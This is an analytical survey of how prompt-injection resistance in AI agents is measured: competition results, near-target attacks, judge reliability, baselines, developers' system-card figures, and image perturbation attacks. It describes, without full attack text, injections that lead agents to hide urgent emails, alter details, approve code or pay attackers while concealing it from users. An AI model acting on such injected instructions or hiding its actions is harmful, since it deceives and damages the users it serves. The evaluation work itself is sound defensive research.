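Researchers wrote AgentDojo's injections. To find out what a crowd of motivated people could do, Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Of their about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

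The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with specialised tools such as home automation, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with one marked place for the attacker's text. The agent then had a single turn but could make several tool calls during it. The harmful action was always related to the agent's work. For example, an assistant checking for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

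In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. Users tend to read an agent's final answer and not the long log of its actions, so an attack that the agent mentions in its answer is much easier to catch. The competition therefore used two judges in 32 of its 41 scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Seven other scenarios used only the program, so concealment didn't count there, and two used only the language model.

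The second judge lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the concealment test, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 carried it out in between 1% and 3% of attempts, and 24% of those passed. The lower rate is suitable where someone would notice the action mentioned in the agent's answer and reverse it. If the agent can send money or delete files, the damage is done by the time anyone reads the answer, so the higher rate is the relevant one. The organisers took the pass mark of 7 from earlier competitions and didn't check it against this data.

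The choice of denominator has an even larger effect. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and the published rates count every try, which gives 3.2% across all models. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. Counting scenarios instead of tries raises Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 0.5% to 35%, because at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. At least one attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

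It is safer to read the rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues as a comparison of models under generous conditions than as a ceiling. The researchers describe them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates average over beginners and failed experiments, and a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results. An expert with the same information could well exceed the average.

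The competition compared models fairly carefully. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so people couldn't choose targets by reputation, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Some differences in test conditions remained. Three models couldn't process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 16.2% of attempts succeeding. Most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but three, including Gemini, ran with it on. These differences probably don't explain the seventeenfold gap between the top and bottom of the table, but they could easily change the order of models in the middle.

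### From a competition to a reusable test set

The organisers also built a test set of 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the whole set against the 13 original models and two others. Attacks succeeded in 53% of trials against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model.

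Attacks in the set transfer unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of trials against every other model, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Jain and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the smaller experiment described above. Hofer and colleagues also found that injections a program had optimised on small open models didn't work on GPT-5.

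The 2,679 attacks are a limited measure of resistance because attacks transfer unevenly between models. Most of them came from the weaker models, so a strong model can resist nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to the kind of attack that beat Opus. The set also favors models that weren't in the competition, because it contains no attacks designed for them. Opus's 2.5% rate amounts to about 67 successful attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had beaten it in the competition worked again, so they probably account for 22 or more of the 67. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models added later, had a rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of that gap may be due to the lack of attacks designed for the newer model.

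The test set also lacks variety, because the organisers removed only exact copies. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan has kept most of the attack texts private, which makes it harder to train a model on that template, but it gave each developer the attacks on that developer's own models. The next section discusses the scores on this test set that developers now quote when they release models.

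### Targets close to the user's task

In the tests described so far, the tester chooses the harmful action in advance and varies the wording of the attack. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the action instead. Suppose a user asks for a workshop announcement based on some planning notes. An injection in the notes could tell the model to drop the announcement and print "HACKED", or to write the announcement but change the start time from 10 to 11. A model may have learned to reject the first injection because it obviously abandons the task, but still accept the second because it looks like part of the task.

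Gong and colleagues call the second kind a near target. For each ordinary task, they took a correct answer or tool call and had a language model propose versions that were mostly right but contained an error or something harmful. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to set up a monthly payment of 50. AgentDojo's own injection tells the agent to change the user's password. The near targets are a payment that starts a day late, which is incorrect, and a payment of 51, which counts as harmful. They used the same three attacks per position on every model, without adapting them.

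The table gives the success rate of a single attempt on AgentDojo, counting only the places where the agent read the attacker's text.

| Model | AgentDojo's own targets | Near target, incorrect | Near target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
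| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 9.6% | 2.2% |

The models are practically indistinguishable in the first column, and all look close to safe. In the second, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 17 times its rate in the first and four times Claude Opus 5's. With three attempts per position, it reaches 32.4%, compared with 2.3% for AgentDojo's own targets.

Part of this increase could come from a difference in how success is checked. An attack on a near target succeeds if the agent makes a tool call with the specified details, while AgentDojo's own targets require a change in the simulated environment. Gong and colleagues therefore don't claim that near targets help an attacker who has one particular goal. But they also ran the comparison on ten sets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, where the same language model judged both kinds of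 target. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose even more there, from 0.1% to 15.9% of attempts, so most of the effect must be real.

Many incorrect near targets, such as a payment that goes out a day late, would be of little use to a criminal. Harmful near targets are closer to what people fear, and they succeeded in only 2.1% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the percentages, there were about 140 positions, so the rise from 0.8% to 2.1% is probably from one success to three, which could be chance. The attack generator also knew the user's request and the correct answer, which an outsider usually wouldn't. Still, the results show that a near-zero AgentDojo rate is weak evidence that an attacker can't quietly corrupt an answer. For a company whose agent summarises contracts or medical notes, a wrong detail may be the worst outcome.

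### When the judge is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested agents that work on a real computer. Their benchmark has 40 tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, and 56 attacks hidden in files, settings and program output. Unlike agents in a simulated bank with tidy records, these agents can do harm that no checking program was written to detect, so each run was scored twice. A program looked for traces of the attack, such as a changed password file or a message to the attacker's server. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, also read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions.

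Averaged over 19 models, the attack success rate per run was 19.6% when the language model judged the runs and 15.4% when the program did. The rates differ partly because the two judges define success differently, since an agent may start to follow an injection without leaving any trace that the program checks for. For individual models, the gap could be much wider and in either direction. The language model found more compromised runs than the program for Llama 3.2 3B (29.9% against 16.2%) but fewer for GPT-5.4 (12.6% against 19.6%). So a tester can't correct for the choice of judge by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

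Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well the judges agreed with people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.53 against the human consensus and tended to miss compromised runs. A panel of three language models from different companies scored 0.92. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should check a sample by hand and publish the agreement. Gong and colleagues also did this, and their judge matched the majority of three experts in 91% to 93% of cases.

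Even excellent agreement may not be enough when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and that a judge detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, about 20 attempts. The judge is right about 98% of the time, but it flags 29 attempts as successes, which gives a success rate of 2.9% instead of 1%. If 500 attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have flagged 460, which is only 8% too low. A success rate below the judge's false positive rate means very little until a person has read the flagged cases.

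Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem in the same benchmark, because its runs kept hitting the test's spending limit. An agent that runs out of money halfway through may never reach the malicious file, or may stop before acting on it, and the test counts either outcome as resistance. The language model counted 3.2% of Sonnet's runs as compromised, the lowest rate of the 19, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that figure as robustness. The program counted 11.4%, which puts Sonnet in seventh place, and the limit may have lowered that figure too.

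Sonnet's benign utility, the share of tasks it completed without an attack, suggested that something was wrong. It was 62.5%, compared with 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. When a stronger model does worse at ordinary work, there is reason to suspect the test conditions before concluding that the model is cautious.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple command-line agent and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because attacks that worked once often fail on a second try, as the Gray Swan reruns show. But a success rate measured in one agent program doesn't necessarily apply to the same model in another.

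### What happens without an attack

A model sometimes does what an attacker wants even without an attack. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) hid injections in long documents to test whether they could get a language model to praise a weak paper, shortlist a job candidate, approve a code change or add a link to an email summary. They also ran every task on documents without injections. GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes with no injection and 27% when the injection was a plain instruction to approve. The plain instruction therefore apparently had no effect, but without the clean run it would have seemed to succeed about a quarter of the time. An injection that claimed to come from someone in authority raised approvals to 89%.

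Testers can use this no-attack baseline in two ways. The simpler is to subtract it from the success rate under attack, and by this measure the authority attack added 62 percentage points. Gong and colleagues instead compare each attacked run with a clean run of the same task, and count a success only if the unwanted result was absent from the clean run. That works well when the model gives the same answer each time. If GPT-4o approved each change at random with a probability of 27%, an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed on about 20% of changes (0.73 × 0.27), because the model would reject them in the clean run and approve them in the attacked one. When a model's answers vary, testers should therefore repeat the clean run or use subtraction.

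Evaluators need to measure the baseline again whenever they add a defence. When Liu and colleagues added a warning about injections to the instructions of a small Llama model, its approvals of clean code rose from 13% to 29%, while the attack still succeeded in 93% of cases. Only tests on clean documents can expose a detector that flags everything. DataSentinel caught every injected paper but also flagged every clean one. A detector based on DeBERTa, a small language model, flagged no clean documents but missed every attack.

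The baseline matters less when the attacker wants something unusual, because an agent asked to pay an electricity bill will hardly ever send money to a stranger's account by accident. The baseline matters a great deal for approvals, ratings and other yes-or-no decisions, where current models still do badly. Averaged over Liu and colleagues' four tasks, the authority attack succeeded in 61% of cases against GPT-5.6, compared with a baseline of 8%. Each task had only 100 documents, so the margin of error for a single task can be nearly 10 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the 53-point gap.

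### What a usable result states

A reader needs the items in the table to judge a prompt injection result or compare it with another. The right-hand column gives them for Ma and colleagues' test of PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. If a test limits cost or the number of steps, the result should also include the number of runs that hit the limit and the number that never reached the attacker's text.

| Item | Example |
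|---|---|
| Model, surrounding software and safeguards | GPT-4o-mini as an AgentDojo agent, with PIGuard filtering what its tools return |
| Ordinary tasks | 57 banking, chat and travel tasks |
| Where the attacker writes, and what the attacker knows | Content that the tools return; the attacker sees how often an injection works, but not the defence or the user's request |
| Target action | Chosen in advance, such as a payment to the attacker's account |
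| Attempts | One standard injection, or six rounds of rewriting |
| Check for success | A program that inspects the simulated environment; no concealment required |
| Attack success rate and its denominator | 0.0% of 389 test cases with the standard injection, 28.0% with rewriting |
| No-attack baseline | Probably near zero, since the ordinary tasks don't call for the attacker's action |
| Benign utility | 43.9%, compared with 66.7% without the filter |
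| Utility under attack | 34.4% with rewritten injections, compared with 41.4% without the filter |
| Uncertainty | A single run without confidence intervals; many test cases share the same malicious goal |

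## Reading the prompt injection results that developers publish

Most people who choose an AI model never run a prompt injection test. They rely on the system card, the developer's report on a new model's tests and results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from early September 2026, show how much care readers need to take with these results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November. The card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has its own section on prompt injection, so the figures below may not hold for that model.

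### Five results for one model

Depending on the test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in anything from 0.07% to 56.87% of attempts.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan test set | Fixed attacks from public competitions | Up to 15 | 0.1% at one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker | Program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
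| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, trained longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Fixed attacks by professionals | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect what the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browsing test, the safeguard is auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

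The Gray Swan figures come from a newer version of the test set described in the previous section. This version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks are fixed, so 15 attempts means 15 prewritten attacks, none of them adjusted in response to earlier results.

The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an attacking program that Gray Swan developed. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newest ones. Training on the exact test scenarios helps Shade, but it can't adapt to Fable 5.1's responses, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better.

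The stronger version of Shade raised the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 sixfold on the same scenarios. For Claude Opus 5, a model from July, the rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Opus 5 therefore looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much less safe against the newer one.

Anthropic treats the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers don't know how their target is set up and risk being detected with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for a company's private agent but less convincing for a coding agent sold publicly, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise. Anthropic does plan to use the stronger attacker for its main coding test from now on.

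A company can't tell from these results whether Fable 5.1 is safer operating a computer or writing code. In the table, it appears much safer operating a computer, but on the Gray Swan set the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use and 0.3% in coding.

Anthropic ran the browsing test in Claude Cowork, a product that always has the probes switched on. No customer can therefore get the configuration that produced the 2.64% rate, and the 0% rate applies only to customers who use auto mode. Other customers have the probes alone, and Anthropic doesn't publish a rate for that configuration.

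By the rule of three, the 0% is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.7% in scenarios like these. That bound applies only to attacks of the same quality as those tested, which the professionals developed on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then reused. An injection that looks like a normal part of the job could also get past both the probes and the tool-call classifier. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two independently, because the probes inspect incoming text and the classifier inspects outgoing actions, but such an injection could look normal in both.

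### Attempts and scenarios

In computer use, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Opus 5 has the higher attack success rate per attempt (0.18% versus 0.07%), while Fable 5.1 has the higher rate per scenario (14% versus 7%). With so few successes, neither difference means much, but a developer could favour either model by choosing which rate to report.

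In coding, the two rates diverge because some scenarios are harder than others, as in the tests described earlier. If every attempt had the same 9.26% chance of success, the older attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, but in nine of them all 200 attempts failed.

The probes' value also depends on whether a reader is concerned with single attempts or repeated ones. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The probes therefore remove more than three-quarters of the risk for a company whose agent may come across a single malicious file, but do almost nothing against someone who can try 200 times unnoticed. They may help more in practice, because each attempt they flag gives the company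 a chance to notice the attack.

### When an older model answers

Fable 5.1 also has safeguards unrelated to prompt injection. Classifiers check for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Claude Opus 4.8 handles flagged cyber requests and Opus 5 flagged biology requests. Anthropic's September results include these answers because customers receive them.

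| Test of Fable 5.1 (no injection safeguards) | Share handled by an older model | Successful attacks through an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan test set | 23% of runs | 1 of 5 |
| Coding, older attacker | 95% of requests | All |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% of requests | All |
| Computer use | 10% of requests | 1 of 2 |
| Browsing | 16% of attempts | 21 of 29 |

The 9.26% in the older coding test therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. In browsing, about 12% of attempts succeeded when an older model took over, compared with about 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session.

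No attack succeeded in the coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly, which numbered 369 in the older test and 2,826 in the stronger one. These results don't establish that Fable 5.1 itself is nearly immune in coding, because the classifier decided which requests reached it. The classifier may have sent the most dangerous injections to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the milder ones. Checking this would require running every attack on Fable 5.1 with the classifier off. Anthropic no longer allows outside testers to do that, because it wants tighter security around its more capable models.

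Anthropic's earlier results give a better idea of how much the fallbacks matter. The July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has results for the older coding attacker from before Anthropic counted fallbacks. Claude Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in this test, and with step-by-step reasoning on, the attacker succeeded in about 0.3% of attempts and 7 of 40 scenarios in both cards, which suggests that the test itself didn't change. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68% in the later card, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of its requests.

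The effect is largest for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions, and attacks on it succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in July. In September, the rate for Fable 5 was 9.70%, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests. In this test, a safeguard meant to stop users from misusing the model had made attacks on the product succeed about 20 times as often. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

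Anthropic concludes that fallbacks do no harm on the Gray Swan set, because attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 handled. This is weak evidence, since the percentages come from one successful attack on Opus 4.8 and four on Fable 5.1. The two groups of runs also contain different mixes of tasks. About half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than 10% of the computer use runs, where most of the successful attacks occurred. Opus 4.8 therefore handled a larger share of the scenarios in which attacks rarely work on either model. Comparing the models separately on each kind of task would be fairer.

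### GPT-6 Astra: 99.79% and 8.5%

OpenAI tests for prompt injection mainly with GPT-Red, an automated agent that writes attacks and tries them on a model. In the GPT-Red tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also ran 1,810 attacks from its competitions against Astra with safeguards on, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios.

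Both results can be correct. The 99.79% is a defence rate per query, or an attack success rate of 0.21%. If each query carried that risk independently, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3.1% of the time.

Repetition therefore explains only part of the gap. For at least one of 15 attempts to succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, a single attempt must succeed at least 0.6% of the time on average, and more often if some scenarios are easier than others. Each Gray Swan attempt was thus at least about three times as likely to succeed as a GPT-Red attempt.

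One likely reason is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra learned to resist attacks from the same kind of program that later tested it. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate on OpenAI's own test fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's set, the attacker's success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of three, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but a larger drop on OpenAI's test is what one would expect if Astra had learned to resist some patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks in addition to becoming more resistant in general.

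OpenAI guards against this problem in its tests of fixed jailbreaks. Half of those prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar split for its prompt injection tests, where one would be just as useful.

An automated attacker is still useful because it can produce far more attacks than a team of people, and a developer can run it on every version of a model before release. A sudden fall in the defence rate would be a clear warning, but a rise is harder to interpret, at least until an outside attacker confirms it.

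The source of an attack also affects what a result means. Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks on what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. These attacks are direct injections, so the figure is weak evidence of how Astra would handle a malicious email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found that the previous generation failed rarely when attackers typed into the chat and more often when the attack arrived through tools or outside content.

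### Why developers retire tests

OpenAI no longer reports two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because nearly all recent models score close to the maximum on them. Anthropic replaced a Gray Swan benchmark called ART with the current test set for the same reason.

A saturated test can't show whether a new model is better than the last one. Suppose one model resists 998 of 1,000 attacks and its successor resists 999. The difference of one attack could easily be luck, and even a perfect score would be only two attacks better than the first model's.

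Models can saturate a test and still be insecure. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker had broken the newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. The coding tests differ, so the results don't show that Claude got worse, but a buyer would have been wrong to take the February result as proof that coding agents were safe.

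When a developer retires a test, readers can no longer follow results over time, and the public will not notice if an old attack starts working again after an update. The developer could avoid this by continuing to run the old tests and publishing only the failures, which would add a few lines to a 200-page system card.

### The same model in two reports

In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts from the Gray Swan set would succeed against Opus 5 in 2.0% of scenarios. In September the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had not announced any change to the model, but the test had changed. Gray Swan had expanded it from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and the results now included fallbacks.

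Results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the new attacks are harder to resist. Its rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card, which used nearly the same enlarged set. Opus 5's rate rose proportionally much more, so fallbacks may account for some of its increase. Separating the two effects would require a run that changes only the attacks or only the fallbacks.

Readers are most likely to go wrong by comparing a new model's score with an old model's score from an older card, which may use a different version of the test. On the same version, Opus 5 scored 4.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, a nearly fivefold improvement between July and September. The older card's score for Opus 5 was 2.0%, which would suggest that the risk had only halved.

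A new version of a test can also make models look better. Anthropic's browsing test had 129 scenarios in July and 110 in September. Opus 5's attack success rate without safeguards, again with reasoning on, fell from 3.70% to 2.09% of attempts, and Sonnet 5's fell from 0.93% to 0.28%, probably because the September scenarios were easier. It is safest to compare models only within one table, using the newest card's figures for the older models.

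### Results under the wrong label

Gray Swan found an error in the tests it had run for earlier Anthropic cards. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they act, which Anthropic calls thinking, and the cards gave separate results with and without it. A change in Anthropic's software had switched thinking on whenever a tester didn't set the option, so the Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used it. Anthropic disclosed the error in the September card and corrected the coding and computer-use results.

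The correction greatly changed the results for Opus 5 in computer use. In the July card, the attack success rate was 0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without, so the setting seemed not to matter. The corrected rates in September were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Anthropic had also begun to include fallbacks, but those can hardly explain the increase without thinking, since the rate with thinking fell. A customer who had switched thinking off in July to save money would have underestimated the risk about ninefold.

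The correction didn't always make a model look worse. Sonnet 5's rate without thinking in the same test fell from 6.04% to 4.86%. Readers had little chance of spotting the problem from outside, although nearly equal results from two supposedly different settings are always a reason to check the configuration. Testers can guard against this problem by recording the settings the model actually used in each run, not just the ones they meant to use.

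### Comparing developers

The September cards come unusually close to allowing a direct comparison between companies. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks and GPT-6 Astra on 1,810, all from the same two rounds of competitions. Both developers report the rate of attack success within 15 attempts, which was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Gray Swan tested the two models under different conditions. It ran Fable 5.1 without its prompt injection safeguards but with the classifiers that trigger fallbacks, so Opus 4.8 handled part of the test. It ran Astra with safeguards that OpenAI doesn't describe in detail. If those safeguards gave Astra any protection against injection, Fable 5.1's lead is more impressive.

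Fable 5.1's result is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the published rate to a little more than double it. Even double would be far below 8.5%, so Fable 5.1 very probably resists these particular attacks better, but the exact ratio between the two rates is too uncertain to quote.

Anthropic's own comparison with other companies is looser. Anthropic reports 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the rivals in its chart, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It didn't test Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on computer-use scenarios, which were the hardest for Fable 5.1, so Qwen's average may look better than it should.

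Another source of unfairness is the test set's bias against models that people attacked in the competitions. Anthropic handled this well. In July, it included one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but warned that its result wasn't directly comparable. In September, it left such models out of the comparison.

### Should developers test their own models?

Developers can test a model before its release, when a bad result can still delay the launch. They can also switch safeguards on and off and see which model answered each request. Without that access, nobody would have known that Opus 4.8 answered the request in every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in coding. Anthropic also published a 56.87% attack success rate against its own new model, which a company seeking only good publicity would be unlikely to do.

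Developers choose which tests to run, when to retire them and which results to emphasise. In June 2026 Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In Anthropic's July browsing test without safeguards, however, attacks on the same model succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and 71 of 129 scenarios.

Public statements can also go further than the cards. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who promoted Opus 5 in July as "our least prompt injectable model yet". In the card, Anthropic claimed only that it was the most robust Opus model. Sonnet 5 had done better than Opus 5 in the card's coding and browsing tests without safeguards.

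Using an outside company solves part of this problem. Gray Swan built the shared test set, ran it for both developers and found the error in its earlier work. But Gray Swan also supplies Anthropic with Shade, and the developers still decide which of its results to publish and which settings it may test under. Anthropic requires testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, which is reasonable as a security measure but means outsiders can no longer measure the model without those classifiers.

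Neither card's prompt injection results include benign utility. Anthropic's auto mode stopped every attack in the browsing test, but the results table doesn't show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with auto mode on. The filter PIGuard achieved a similar zero attack success rate, but with it the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. A buyer considering auto mode should therefore run a sample of the company's own tasks with it on and off before relying on the browsing result.

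## Measuring resistance to adversarial perturbation

A prompt injection test usually lets the attacker write any text, but most perturbation tests allow only small changes to an input. A large change can alter the correct answer, as when someone replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog. The tester limits how much each input may change, searches within that limit for a version that the model gets wrong, and counts the inputs for which the search finds none.

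### How much the attacker may change

A digital image is a list of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. Researchers normally divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. They then choose a way to measure the distance d(x, z) between the original image x and an altered image z, and set a limit on that distance, called epsilon (ε). The attacker may use any valid image z for which d(x, z) ≤ ε.

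The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Under the common limit of 8/255, an attacker may shift every value in the image by up to 8 steps of 255. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on it restricts the overall change, so the attacker can alter a few values a lot or many values a little. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value by 255 steps, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8.

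An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows some changes that the usual L2 limit of 0.5 rules out, and vice versa. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit. But the L2 limit also lets an attacker change a single value by 127/255, which is far above the L-infinity limit. A model can therefore do well under one measure and badly under the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten well-known CIFAR-10 models at several limits under three distance measures, on the grounds that a single measure can hide the worst failures.

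The size of the perturbation limit matters just as much. In Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, one training method gave over 70% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity limit of 0.015 (about 4/255) and 47% at 0.031 (about 8/255). Readers therefore need both the distance measure and the limit to interpret a robustness figure such as 70%.

### Robust accuracy

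Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. For n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images i for which f(z) = yᵢ for every z with d(xᵢ, z) ≤ ε).

Testers cannot try every permitted version of an image. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions. Testers instead run an attack on each image and count the image as robust if the attack fails.

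Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 images right when they are clean and 7,300 right under attack. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 73%. The attack succeeded on 2,200 of the 9,500 images the model had classified correctly, so the attack success rate is 23%. The model's error rate under attack is higher, at 27%, because it also counts the 500 images the model got wrong without an attack.

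An attack success rate reported alone can make a poor classifier look robust. If another model classifies 5,000 of 10,000 images correctly when they are clean and 4,500 correctly under attack, attacks succeed on only 10% of the images it first got right, but its robust accuracy is 45%. The model with the higher attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 73%.

When testers use several attacks, they should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies 7,600 of 10,000 images correctly under attack A and 7,500 under attack B, but only 7,300 under both. Its robust accuracy is 73%, not 75% or the average of the two attacks' results, because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked on each image. Athalye and colleagues recommend this method.

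When an attack fails on an image, the model may be robust on that image, or the attack may have missed a version that would have fooled it. Any robustness score based on attacks is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. How much the score might overstate robustness depends on how hard the tester tried to fool the model, and some early scores were far too high.

### Defences that hid the gradient

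Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each colour value rose slightly. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings it back within the limit on total change if necessary, and repeats.

Some defences make the gradient useless to attacks such as PGD without making the model much harder to fool, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every colour value to one of ten levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny perturbation usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the model still exist within the perturbation limit, but PGD doesn't find them and the tester records a high robust accuracy.

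Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each was claimed to resist an attacker who knows the model's weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's developers had set. The table shows three of them.

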